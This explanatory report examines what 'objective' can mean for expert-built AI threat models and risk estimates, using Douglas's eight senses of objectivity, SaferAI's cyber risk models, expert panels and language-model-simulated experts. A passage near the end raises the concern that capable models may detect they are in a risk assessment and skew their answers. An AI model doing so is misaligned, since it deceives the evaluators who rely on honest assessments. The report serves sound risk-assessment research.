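# What kind of objectivity can expert-built AI threat models claim?

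## What is an AI threat model, and what could make one objective?

An AI threat model is a structured account of how an AI system could lead to a specified harm. It covers who or what acts, by which steps, and against which defences. AI companies write them for their most capable systems, and independent research groups write them too. Experts then judge how likely the steps are, and analysts combine those judgements into figures that they offer to companies and governments as a basis for decisions. Few of these harms have happened often enough to check the figures against a record, so the figures' authority depends heavily on how people produced them. Supporters may call a figure objective while critics call it subjective, and both can be right because each word has several meanings.

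The term "threat model" comes from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of something such as a piece of data or a computer system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) keeps the term for cases with an adversary who intends harm, and treats threat modelling as one branch of risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) also applies the term to loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and there may be no human attacker. This report uses the broader sense because the same questions about objectivity arise whether the actor is a criminal or a machine.

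Jackson and colleagues trace the wider practice of risk modelling to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability, and used the logical connections between them to calculate the probability of the whole accident. AI risk modellers have adopted this procedure, though the ways AI can fail are much harder to list in advance.

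### Three products in one ransomware attack

People discussing AI risk can easily confuse three things that experts produce: a causal story, a report of belief and a calculated output. An invented example shows how they differ.

A threat model might describe a criminal group that wants to extort money from small accountancy firms. The group looks for firms whose client website runs software with a known flaw, and uses an AI system to write code that exploits it. It then takes over an administrator's account, copies the client files, encrypts the originals, and demands payment for the key and for keeping quiet. The obstacles it faces are software updates, network monitoring and backups. This model contains no numbers, and a critic can dispute it without using any. An investigator might object, for example, that such groups usually buy stolen passwords and don't need to exploit a flaw.

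An analyst then asks a security expert how likely the group is to get into a firm's network with the AI system's help. The expert's best guess is 30%, and she is 80% confident that the true value lies between 15% and 50%. Her answer is an elicited probability, a report of what one person believes on the evidence she has.

Last, the analyst estimates the risk by collecting the remaining quantities and multiplying them, once for a world in which criminals have the AI system and once for one in which they do not.

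| Quantity (all figures invented) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups attempting this attack | 40 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 25 | 30 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of taking over the network, once in | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of copying and encrypting the files, once in control | 60% | 70% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $12 million | $31.5 million |

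Expected yearly damage is N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃) × D, where N is the number of groups, A is the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the three p's are the chances that each successive step works, and D is the damage from one success. Each chance after the first must be calculated given that the earlier steps worked, or the multiplication is invalid. Without AI, 1,000 attempts at a 6% chance of success give 60 successful attacks a year. With AI, 1,500 attempts at 10.5% give about 158. The difference in expected damage, $19.5 million a year, is the *uplift*, the increase in risk that access to the AI system causes.

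Any one of the three can be wrong while the others are right. If the expert's 30% should have been 15%, the story and the arithmetic are still sound, but the estimate with AI falls to $15.75 million and most of the uplift disappears. If instead the investigator is right about stolen passwords, the expert may have judged the exploit well, but her answer matters little because it concerns a step that the criminals skip.

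Real models have the same basic structure but many more parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine, built mostly at the research organisation SaferAI. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Two concern ransomware, one against small enterprises and one against large ones, and the researchers paired them to explore whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims. For the attack steps, they drew on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into fourteen tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing credentials. They also used ranges instead of single numbers. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The result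 is a spread of possible damages, which lets an analyst state the chance that yearly damage exceeds a given sum.

The separation goes back to 1981, when Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed that a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Touzet and colleagues build on that definition. A threat model supplies the scenario. When data are thin, elicitation often supplies the likelihood and sometimes the size of the consequences. The risk estimate combines all three.

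Touzet and colleagues also warn against using test scores in place of risk estimates. AI developers mostly publish scores that show what a system can do, and many set score thresholds that trigger extra precautions. A score is an input to a risk estimate, but it does not measure harm or show how many criminals would use the system, whom they would attack or how well the victims could defend themselves.

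A probability of catastrophe can also be stated without a threat model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a panel of experts put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity. A group of four AI models, asked a similar question, gave a median of 6%. The report also cites a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The estimates may differ partly because extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity are different events. None of the three figures commits its source to a particular sequence of events, so a critic has no step to dispute.

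### Who builds these products, and who uses them

AI companies write threat models about their own systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's safety policy, which defines threat modelling as a structured process of identifying how different actors could use advanced AI to produce specific outcomes, in this case catastrophic ones. It finds Meta's causal pathways to these outcomes too coarse and recommends that the company set out the individual steps, for instance in the branching diagrams that nuclear engineers use.

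Research groups usually work outside the companies and bring in specialists. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) show an expert a test task and ask her to imagine an AI system for which this is the hardest task it can solve, where solving means succeeding more than nine times in ten. She then estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to complete a given step. She gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and her confidence that the true value lies between those two. The researchers aim to repeat the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty, which yields a curve relating the system's ability to the group's chance of success. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers together and may then revise them.

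That sequence is a modified Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates over repeated rounds, see one another's answers and reasons anonymously, and may revise their estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits this design to 1963 work by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, and notes that structured elicitation of this kind has since become standard in high-stakes fields.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues' intended users are security teams choosing which defences to strengthen, evaluators deciding which tests to build, AI companies weighing a release, and regulators setting limits on acceptable risk. The team nevertheless advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers at this stage. It says it published them so that experts could see precisely where they disagree. Even a badly wrong figure can help with that, but a regulator deciding whether to ban or permit something needs a more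 accurate one.

Regulators have nonetheless begun to ask for such work. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats the products as separate duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the code commit to developing risk scenarios, then modelling each risk, estimating it, and deciding whether it is acceptable. They report the assessment to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. The code's full text, in the Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires companies to estimate when their models will reach a higher tier of risk. They may give this estimate as a probability distribution and take elicited opinion into account, including surveys and aggregate forecasts. The code asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues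 found no consensus on what that is after a workshop with 22 experts.

### What a probability reports, and when it is calibrated

The ransomware expert's 30% describes her opinion, whereas a probability for a roulette wheel describes how often an outcome turns up over many spins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that philosophers and cognitive scientists routinely model opinions as probabilities and learning as the revision of those probabilities. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed this approach separately in the 1920s and 1930s, tied it to betting. An expert who believes to degree 30% that a break-in will succeed regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. The rules of probability test whether her opinions are consistent. If she also gave 80% to failure, she would willingly pay $1.10 for two tickets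 that are certain to return one dollar between them. But a colleague who gives the break-in a 5% chance can be just as consistent, so a second test is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the break-ins to which a well-calibrated expert gives 30%, about three in ten succeed. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and calibration is only one of the qualities that make a forecast good. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are useless. A second forecaster announces 90% on every day that turns out wet and 10% on every day that turns out dry. He is miscalibrated, since it rained on all of his 90% days rather than nine-tenths of them, yet he was closer to the truth each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's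 *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* credits James Joyce with this objection to calibration as a measure of how good a person's beliefs are.

Philosophers call degrees of belief "subjective" probabilities, meaning that they belong to a particular person. The term doesn't imply that the person has been careless or has believed what suited her, though it often does in ordinary speech.

### Eight senses of "objective"

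In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas writes that to call a claim objective is to say "I endorse this and you should too." This call to trust has the most force when listeners cannot redo the work themselves, as is usually the case for a minister or company director reading a risk estimate. Douglas wants listeners to be able to check the basis for that trust, so she admits only senses of "objective" that someone could look for in practice. She excludes knowledge that is independent of every human mind, because nobody can tell when they have it. The remaining senses describe features of the process that produced a claim, though she adds that, strictly, the word applies to the outcome of that process.

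She groups these processes into three modes, depending on whether one examines people's interaction with the world, an individual's reasoning, or the social process by which a group reaches a result. The modes contain eight senses of objectivity in total.

Two senses of objectivity concern how people interact with the world. A result has *manipulable* objectivity when people can use it as a tool and reliably get effects. Someone who picks up a glass of water, drinks, refills it and drinks again has excellent reason to trust her beliefs about the glass. Douglas takes her scientific example from Ian Hacking, who points out that researchers who use electrons to make images of other things do not doubt that electrons exist.

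*Convergent* objectivity is the degree to which independent ways of investigating a question give the same result. Douglas uses the example of birdwatching. If a flash of colour in a hedge and a song both suggest the same species, the identification is much safer than it would be from either clue alone, because whatever might mislead the eye, such as poor light, would not normally mislead the ear in the same direction. Agreement is weak evidence when the methods share a source of error; Douglas refers readers to Peter Kosso's 1989 work for a detailed treatment of such independence. Agreement can also be accidental, as when the colour belongs to one bird and the song to another behind it. Restating a result does not add a second line of evidence. A thermometer's Celsius reading always matches its conversion to Fahrenheit, even if the thermometer is broken. An infrared scan that gives nearly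 the same temperature is a real check on the thermometer.

Three senses of objectivity concern an individual's reasoning. *Detached* objectivity means not putting wishes in the place of evidence. It matters when a company assesses the danger of a product it hopes to sell, and equally when a campaigner assesses a product she hopes to stop. *Value-free* objectivity means keeping all values out of the reasoning. Douglas rejects this ideal because researchers have to judge which errors would be worse, and a rule against such judgements only hides them. *Value-neutral* objectivity means taking a considered middle position among contested values, as readers expect from a fair review of a disputed literature. Douglas does not recommend it everywhere, since nobody should look for a midpoint between racism and its opposite.

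The social senses of objectivity bear most directly on expert panels. *Procedural* objectivity is the degree to which a process gives the same outcome whoever carries it out. Douglas takes the label from Allan Megill and draws its history from Theodore Porter, who followed the growth of rule-bound quantification in accounting and engineering. A multiple-choice exam is highly objective in this sense because any two people who mark a paper with the same answer key will arrive at the same score without using their own judgment. This consistency reassures people who have no reason to trust the marker personally, but it does not ensure that the key is correct. If the key has the wrong answer to question 12, every marker will make the same mistake.

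*Concordant* objectivity is agreement among people polled without discussion. If six passers-by separately report that the traffic light was red, their agreement is a reason to believe it. Surveys of AI researchers rely on this sense when they report how many respondents share a view. Douglas thinks the agreement counts for more when no procedure has pushed people towards it. She also points out that a whole group can share an illusion.

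*Interactive* objectivity is the degree to which a claim has been exposed to, and changed by, criticism from a diverse group. For example, the treasurer of an apartment building brings an estimate for a new roof to a meeting of the owners. An owner who works as a builder points out that it omits the scaffolding, a pensioner on a fixed income asks why the roof cannot be patched for another five years, and the family on the top floor reports a leak that nobody had mentioned. The treasurer has to answer each of them, and the estimate changes as a result. A poll at the start of the meeting would not have tested the estimate against these objections. Douglas draws here on Helen Longino, whose conditions for effective criticism include a general responsiveness to it. It is difficult to decide whom to admit. The participants need enough common ground and competence to argue usefully, but a higher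 and more uniform entry requirement makes them more alike and so more likely to share a blind spot.

Applied to the invented ransomware figures, the eight senses would amount to quite different claims.

| Sense | What it would mean for the ransomware example |
|---|---|
| Manipulable | Defenders block the step that the model marks as critical, and successful attacks fall by about the predicted amount |
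| Convergent | Insurance claims and controlled break-in tests, which have different weaknesses, both point to roughly a 30% chance of getting in |
| Detached | The expert does not raise her figure because her employer sells security software |
| Value-free | No ethical or social judgement affects any stage of the analysis |
| Value-neutral | Where the analyst must choose between alarming people needlessly and missing a danger, she takes a considered middle position |
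| Procedural | A second team, following the same written rules, also arrives at $31.5 million |
| Concordant | Ten experts, asked separately, all give answers close to 30% |
| Interactive | Investigators, insurers and past victims attack the scenario and the figures, and the analyst revises both in response |

### Matters of degree, with no core

Douglas insists that all of these senses of objectivity come in degrees. For example, two markers will agree exactly on a multiple-choice paper, but they may differ by a few points on essays with a detailed marking scheme, and by a grade or more without one. Convergence is stronger when the methods are more clearly independent, and interactive objectivity increases with the diversity of the critics and how seriously the group takes them. Longino likewise writes that a method of inquiry is objective to the degree that it "permits transformative criticism."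 The question of whether a threat model is objective should therefore specify the sense and the degree.

Douglas argues that no sense of objectivity is basic enough for the others to follow from it. To reduce one sense to another strictly, as she means it, one would have to show that wherever the first is present the second must be too, and she looks for cases where this fails. With two senses in one mode and three in each of the other two, there are 42 possible reductions across modes, and she discusses only the more plausible ones.

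Procedural objectivity does not make a procedure value-free, because the people who design it decide what it counts and where to set its thresholds. A detached reasoner may also fail to achieve convergence. She may want only the truth and still copy a number wrongly, trust a faulty instrument, or lack the evidence to settle the matter. Douglas argues that convergence is not a kind of agreement among people, because one person can achieve it alone, as the birdwatcher does with her eyes and ears, and a crowd can agree while relying on a single source.

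A handful of counterexamples cannot rule out all 42 possibilities, and Douglas allows that someone with strong enough metaphysical or epistemological assumptions might still find a reduction. But her pattern of argument extends easily to the ransomware example, where anyone who uses the analyst's inputs will calculate $31.5 million. At least the final step is therefore highly objective in the procedural sense, and it would be equally so if the expert had chosen her 30% arbitrarily.

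The senses of objectivity support one another in practice. A fixed procedure leaves less room for wishful thinking, and people who work on related problems and argue about the results will often notice when their evidence fails to converge. Most people who call research objective mean several of these senses at once. The danger is that they switch between senses without noticing and, for example, take proof that a number is repeatable as proof that it is right.

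### Koskinen's alternative, and two more radical ones

Inkeri Koskinen thinks Douglas's senses of objectivity have more in common than Douglas allows. In *Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity*, Koskinen (2018) proposes that to call something objective is to say that people can rely on it because someone has averted important epistemic risks, particularly those that arise from human imperfection. An epistemic risk is a risk of error at any point in producing knowledge. On this account, each sense on Douglas's list names either such a risk or a strategy against one. Procedural rules guard against individual quirks, and open criticism among people with different values guards against assumptions that individuals cannot see in their own work.

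Koskinen (2020) later made two refinements in *Objectivity in contexts*. She prefers in many cases to speak of mitigating risks, since strategies against error seldom remove it. She also stresses reliance where Douglas stresses trust, because much of what people call objective is a method or a result, which can disappoint us but cannot betray our trust as a person can. The same paper distinguishes objectivity from good research in general. A researcher who overlooks some data out of ignorance, and includes them as soon as a colleague mentions them, has made a mistake, but it would be odd to accuse her of lacking objectivity. That accusation fits more stubborn failings, such as bias, in one person or a whole research community.

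Paul Hoyningen-Huene goes further and defends a single, abstract core meaning of objectivity. He holds that its supposed senses are criteria for objectivity or means of achieving it. Others would give up the word. Koskinen, in a later survey of the debate, *Values and Objectivity*, reports that Ian Hacking thought the word mainly lifts a statement above the matter at hand, perhaps out of reach of criticism, and that Matthew Brown finds it too entangled with the demand for value-freedom to be worth saving. The word's history offers some support for the sceptics. Koskinen recounts, from the work of Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, that medieval scholars used "objective" for things as they appear to consciousness, nearly the reverse of the modern meaning, and that objectivity became a scientific virtue only in the nineteenth century.

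Someone using a risk estimate can leave much of this dispute open. A unified definition of objectivity would not make a repeatable figure well supported, and a reader who dropped the word would still want to know whether another team could reproduce the figure and whether its critics had been heard. Koskinen's version is useful because it requires anyone who calls a figure objective to name the error that the work protects against. It does not settle which errors are important, since she presents it as a description of how people use the word and expects them to disagree about which risks matter in a given setting. An insurer who prices thousands of policies for small firms may worry most that two analysts would quote different premiums for the same client, and a fixed procedure addresses that problem. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system may be more afraid that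 all the available experts share the same mistaken picture of how criminals work, and a fixed procedure would then only reproduce the mistake more reliably.

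## Would another team following the same procedure reach the same estimate?

To test whether another team would reach the same estimate, researchers can give two teams the same written instructions, keep them apart, and compare the results. So far, AI risk researchers have run only parts of this experiment. The fullest evidence comes from the nine cyber risk models that SaferAI published in December 2025, because the team described its method at length and reported where its estimators disagreed. For one of these risk models, SaferAI put the same questions to human experts and to a language model playing the part of experts. The two sets of answers were close on the chance that a single attack step succeeds, but the resulting estimates of how much AI adds to total damage could differ more than tenfold.

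### Rules and judgement in the six steps

Murray and colleagues build each model in six steps. Each step has written rules, but a second team would have to make its own choices when applying them.

| Step | Main rule | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combine attackers, targets and methods from published lists, then drop unrealistic and duplicate combinations | Which few of 560 combinations to model |
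| 2. Break the attack into parts | Include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack | How finely to divide it |
| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Use historical rates and case studies, and have a specialist review them | Which figures to trust when sources conflict |
| 4. Choose a measure of AI ability | Use tests that are respected, relevant and still too hard for current systems | Which test suits which quantity |
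| 5. Estimate the effect of AI | Ask experts four fixed questions about each quantity at each level of ability | Whom to ask, and everything in their answers |
| 6. Combine the answers | Fit a curve to each answer and sample from the curves | Which curves to use and how much weight each expert gets |

The choice of scenarios affects the findings. Murray and colleagues favour attacks that criminals already carry out often, and they keep only those in which they expect AI to help noticeably. They find that the best AI systems of late 2025 raise the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. A team that drew scenarios at random from the 560 would probably find a lower share, since it would also draw attacks that AI helps little with.

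An expert asked whether a state-backed group will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about such break-ins. Dividing that question into smaller ones makes it easier to answer and shows where AI matters most, but the analyst must then name particular routes into the network and will miss some. If experts picture different routes when they answer the smaller questions, multiplying their answers gives a probability that doesn't correspond to any possible attack. Murray and colleagues stop dividing when they judge that an expert could estimate each part, but another team could reasonably stop earlier.

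Murray and colleagues ran a small experiment on their review process. They took a ransomware model with twelve probabilities, altered three of them, rewrote the supporting reasons to match, and sent the model to one of their reviewers with a warning that some values might be false. He objected to all three. For example, the team had raised the attackers' chance of running their own code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and he proposed 60%. The team had also cut the attackers' chance of collecting the files they wanted from 90% to 25%, and he replied that he did not expect this step to hold them up much. So a reviewer who is looking for errors can catch ones of 20 to 65 percentage points. The experiment gives less reason to think he would notice a 10-point error in a model he believed was finished, and the team worries that reviewers shift their judgement towards the figures in a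 finished model.

The fourth step is more mechanical. The team looked at more than twenty tests of AI systems' hacking ability and chose two. Cybench contains 40 security puzzles, which the team ranks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. These have no reliable ranking by difficulty, so the team had a language model rank them in four ways and merged the rankings with a voting formula. Anyone with the same rankings would get the same merged list. But neither test covers skills such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, so the experts have to guess how an AI system's success at puzzles carries over to those skills.

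### Four questions for nine experts

In the fifth step, the team follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), published instructions for running a modified Delphi study remotely. A facilitator steers the discussion towards the largest disagreements. Participants use it to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. The analysts then combine the revised answers mathematically.

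Each expert answers four questions with fixed wording, giving her best guess, the two ends of her range and her confidence in that range. The protocol uses this format to reduce overconfidence. Murray and colleagues accept any confidence from 50% to 100%.

Murray and colleagues ran the procedure with human experts for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small enterprise. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. A second team could invite the same 43 people and get a different nine. The model has ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers covers 50 combinations, each with a best guess, a range and a written reason. To save time, the team skipped any step at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. The experts worked through the rest twice, and superforecasters led an online workshop between the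 two rounds.

The nine experts used the confidence questions in very different ways. An expert who puts the number of criminal groups at 200 when her colleagues average 50 has some reason to give a wide range, since they have seen the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. The team therefore calculated, for each expert, the correlation between the width of her ranges and the distance of her best guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The expert at 0.8 generally gave wider ranges when her guesses were further from the average, a pattern almost absent for the expert at 0.08.

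A low correlation may be justified. A specialist who knows something her colleagues don't is right to disagree with them confidently, and Murray and colleagues point out that all nine experts could be far from the truth. The low correlation is still a problem for repeatability because the widths of the experts' ranges feed into the calculation. Two experts with the same best guesses can push the estimate in different directions merely because one habitually gives wider ranges.

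The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, than over probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities also grew with the ability of the imagined AI system. The gap between quantities and probabilities may be partly an effect of scale, since a probability cannot exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no set upper limit. Some answers also contained lapses. One expert, apparently overlooking the figure for attackers without AI, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third as large. Another gave identical answers for all five levels of AI ability.

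### Three ways to combine the same answers

The rule for combining answers can change an estimate as much as the choice of experts can. If three experts put the yearly chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the mean is 7.0% and the median is 1.0%. A third common method, the geometric mean of odds, gives 1.3%. It converts the probabilities to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, takes the cube root of their product and converts the result back to a probability. The table also shows what happens if one expert changes her mind.

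| Combining rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises to 40% | Lowest answer falls to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

All three rules are objective in the procedural sense, yet a regulator who acts on risks above 5% would act on the mean but not on the median or the geometric mean. The mean makes sense if the most worried expert may know something the others have missed, because it lets her answer dominate. The median protects against a careless or eccentric answer, but it also ignores how high the most worried expert's estimate is. The geometric mean responds to ratios, so an expert who lowers her estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% more than halves the result, even though the change is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

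Researchers who study AI risk have not settled on one rule for combining experts' estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, reports medians. Its median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities. If a few experts gave much higher answers, the mean would be well above both figures. Murray and colleagues use three rules at different stages: a median to summarise the first round for discussion, an arithmetic mean for simulated experts, and a mixture of the experts' views for the final estimate.

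For the mixture, the computer picks one expert at random before each round of the Monte Carlo simulation and draws every value from that expert's ranges. Keeping each expert's answers together can change the estimate. Suppose one expert thinks there are 10 criminal groups, each with a 10% chance of success, and another thinks there are 100, each with a 50% chance. If every group attacks once, the first expert expects 1 successful attack and the second expects 50, an average of 25.5. Averaging the inputs first would give 55 groups with a 30% chance each, or 16.5 successful attacks.

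The curve that analysts fit to each answer also affects the estimate. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the team uses a curve with a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are its lower and upper ends and m is the best guess. Suppose the best guess without AI is 40 criminal groups, with ends at 20 and 200. The mean is then 63. An expert who thinks AI will increase the number of groups raises the best guess to 45 but narrows the range to 30–60. The mean falls to 45, so the calculation shows AI reducing the number of groups.

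In two of the nine models, state espionage and ransomware against large enterprises, the estimated damage fell when attackers gained access to the AI systems of late 2025. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would slow or mislead such attackers, and they tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. Another team could avoid the effect of these ranges by choosing a different curve or by asking about changes from the baseline.

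### When attack steps succeed or fail together

Multiplying the steps' probabilities also requires a judgement about how the steps are related. An attack with six necessary steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds 1.6% of the time if the steps are independent and 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together.

Real attacks usually fall somewhere between the two. Suppose half of all firms have poor security, and attackers succeed against them 80% of the time at each step. The other half have good security, and attackers succeed only 20% of the time at each step. The average for every step is still 50%, but the whole attack succeeds 13% of the time, and nearly all of those successes are against the poorly defended firms. An analyst who multiplied the six averages would underestimate the risk by a factor of about eight.

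SaferAI's method allows for this in principle. Murray and colleagues start from the standard rule that the probability of a whole sequence is

P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …,

where the bar means "given that". They then simplify by asking experts about each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, which is enough if nobody can reach a step without having completed all the earlier ones. In the example above, an expert who reasons correctly should raise her estimate for the second step from 50% to 68%, because a firm that has already failed once is probably a poorly defended one. The procedure depends on her doing this every time, and two experts who know the same facts will get different results if one of them forgets.

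The models leave out other connections altogether. A higher chance of success would probably attract more criminals, but the team does not link the two quantities. Most current models treat their quantities as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. But they also explain why modellers hesitate to add links. Five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Each link requires another estimate, and an uncertain estimate may do more harm than leaving the link out. Two competent teams could therefore disagree about which links to include.

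### Asking for the total instead

An analyst could avoid these difficulties by describing an AI system to the experts in detail and asking how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. Their answers could include effects that the SaferAI models omit. For example, many more criminals may take up a type of attack once it becomes profitable, and defenders may spend more on security as their losses grow. Either effect could change the total by more than an error in any single step.

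SaferAI's modellers reply that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that a textbook on elicitation cites older research that supports dividing a problem into parts. Even on narrow questions, experts often interpret the wording differently. The modellers fear that a broad question would make this worse, because each expert would have a different future in mind when answering. A defender also couldn't tell from a single total which step to block. The modellers concede that they don't know whether the gain in accuracy on each part remains once the parts are multiplied together.

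The critics reasonably answer that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. A procedure that asks them only about the steps hides this disagreement. Some of the repeatability gained by dividing up a problem therefore comes from letting the modeller alone decide the structure. A team could test the dispute by asking one group of experts for the total and another for the parts, then comparing the results. SaferAI's modellers would like to use both approaches and correct one with the other, but they have lacked the time and money.

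### Two panels with the same instructions

SaferAI came closest to a repeat with human experts in an earlier pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The pilot covered one step, in which a criminal group creates malware to use against a large American company. The researchers told the experts that such a group succeeds 25% of the time without AI. They then showed the experts five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder.

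The researchers divided the experts into two groups, which received the same data and followed the same process. They put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and included members from the public and private sectors in each. *Scalable Delphi* later found that the two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, with one group consistently lower.

A gap of that size can compound into a much larger one over a long chain. If one panel put each of six steps at 50% and the other put each at 33.4%, their estimates for the whole attack would be 1.6% and 0.14%, which differ by more than a factor of ten. Some of the gaps would cancel out if the panels differed in opposite directions on different steps, as they might.

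The pilot was small, and the experts had only fifteen minutes for each task. Of twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question, so one unusual member could shift a panel's average considerably. Murray and colleagues also excluded two experts' responses after discussions confirmed that those experts had misread the question. This was sensible, but the researchers decided it after seeing the answers, and another team might have kept the responses or let the experts correct them. On the other hand, both panels used the same scenario, 25% baseline and tasks, all set by the same researchers. Two teams that worked separately from the start would have many more ways to differ.

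### Experts that anyone can copy

Procedural objectivity makes the people who carry out a procedure interchangeable. Simulating experts with a language model takes this furthest, since anyone with the same model and instructions can consult the same panel. SaferAI used simulated experts because it could not recruit enough people. Murray and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Eight of the nine threat models take their estimates of what AI adds from these simulated experts. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

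In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the nine human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied, so if the simulated figures for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack were each half the human ones, their product would be an eighth of the human one. The human experts accordingly estimated far larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system than for a less capable one, though they had been told that the more capable system could do everything the other could.

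The estimates can change with the language model used. *Scalable Delphi* reran the same scenario with two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both again tracked the human experts well on probabilities. On the number of attackers and attempts, GPT-5.1 stayed fairly close to the human figures, while Opus 4.1 predicted a larger effect from the most capable AI systems. SaferAI's simulated experts had erred on the low side. A team that used only one model could not tell whether its estimates were too high or too low.

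The choice of model affected the estimates more than the choice of persona. In the first round of the rerun, answers from different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, and answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's views, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Five simulated experts on one model are therefore closer to one expert questioned five times than to a panel of five. Their agreement shows that the procedure is stable, but it is little evidence that the estimate is right.

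A second team might also get different answers if it overlooked details of the exact instructions, such as the lines in which SaferAI tells the model that it has been overconfident in the past and should avoid round numbers. In the rerun, an ambiguous question caused a more serious problem. The briefing on ransom payments stated that 30% of victims pay and that the payment is $550,000 when they do. The question concerned the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts on each model started from the product of the two, $165,000. When the researchers stated the question more clearly, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. They could find and fix the ambiguity easily because they could rerun the panel at will, whereas a team with human experts would have had to call them all back.

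Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper concern about circularity, because simulated experts belong to the same family of systems whose dangers they are estimating. If language models share a blind spot about what language models can do, every repeated estimate will reproduce it. More capable models may also detect that they are taking part in a risk assessment and skew their answers. Jackson and colleagues do not want to rule out simulated experts, because human ones are scarce, but they call for human oversight and checks against outside evidence. They add that policymakers may distrust the results even where the forecasts are good.

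### Two earthquake studies for the same power stations

In the 1980s, two organisations separately estimated how often and how severely earthquakes would shake nuclear power stations in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked for the electricity companies. Both used the same general method, combining the rate of earthquakes in each area with the strength of the shaking they would cause at the site, and both relied on experts to fill gaps in the data. For many sites, Livermore's mean estimates were much higher than EPRI's, though the medians were closer together.

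Livermore questioned individual specialists, whereas EPRI organised earth scientists into six teams that developed their interpretations together. Livermore's means were also sensitive to the views of a single specialist on ground shaking, much as the mean in the three-expert example depends on the person who said 20%. When Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, its estimates moved closer to EPRI's.

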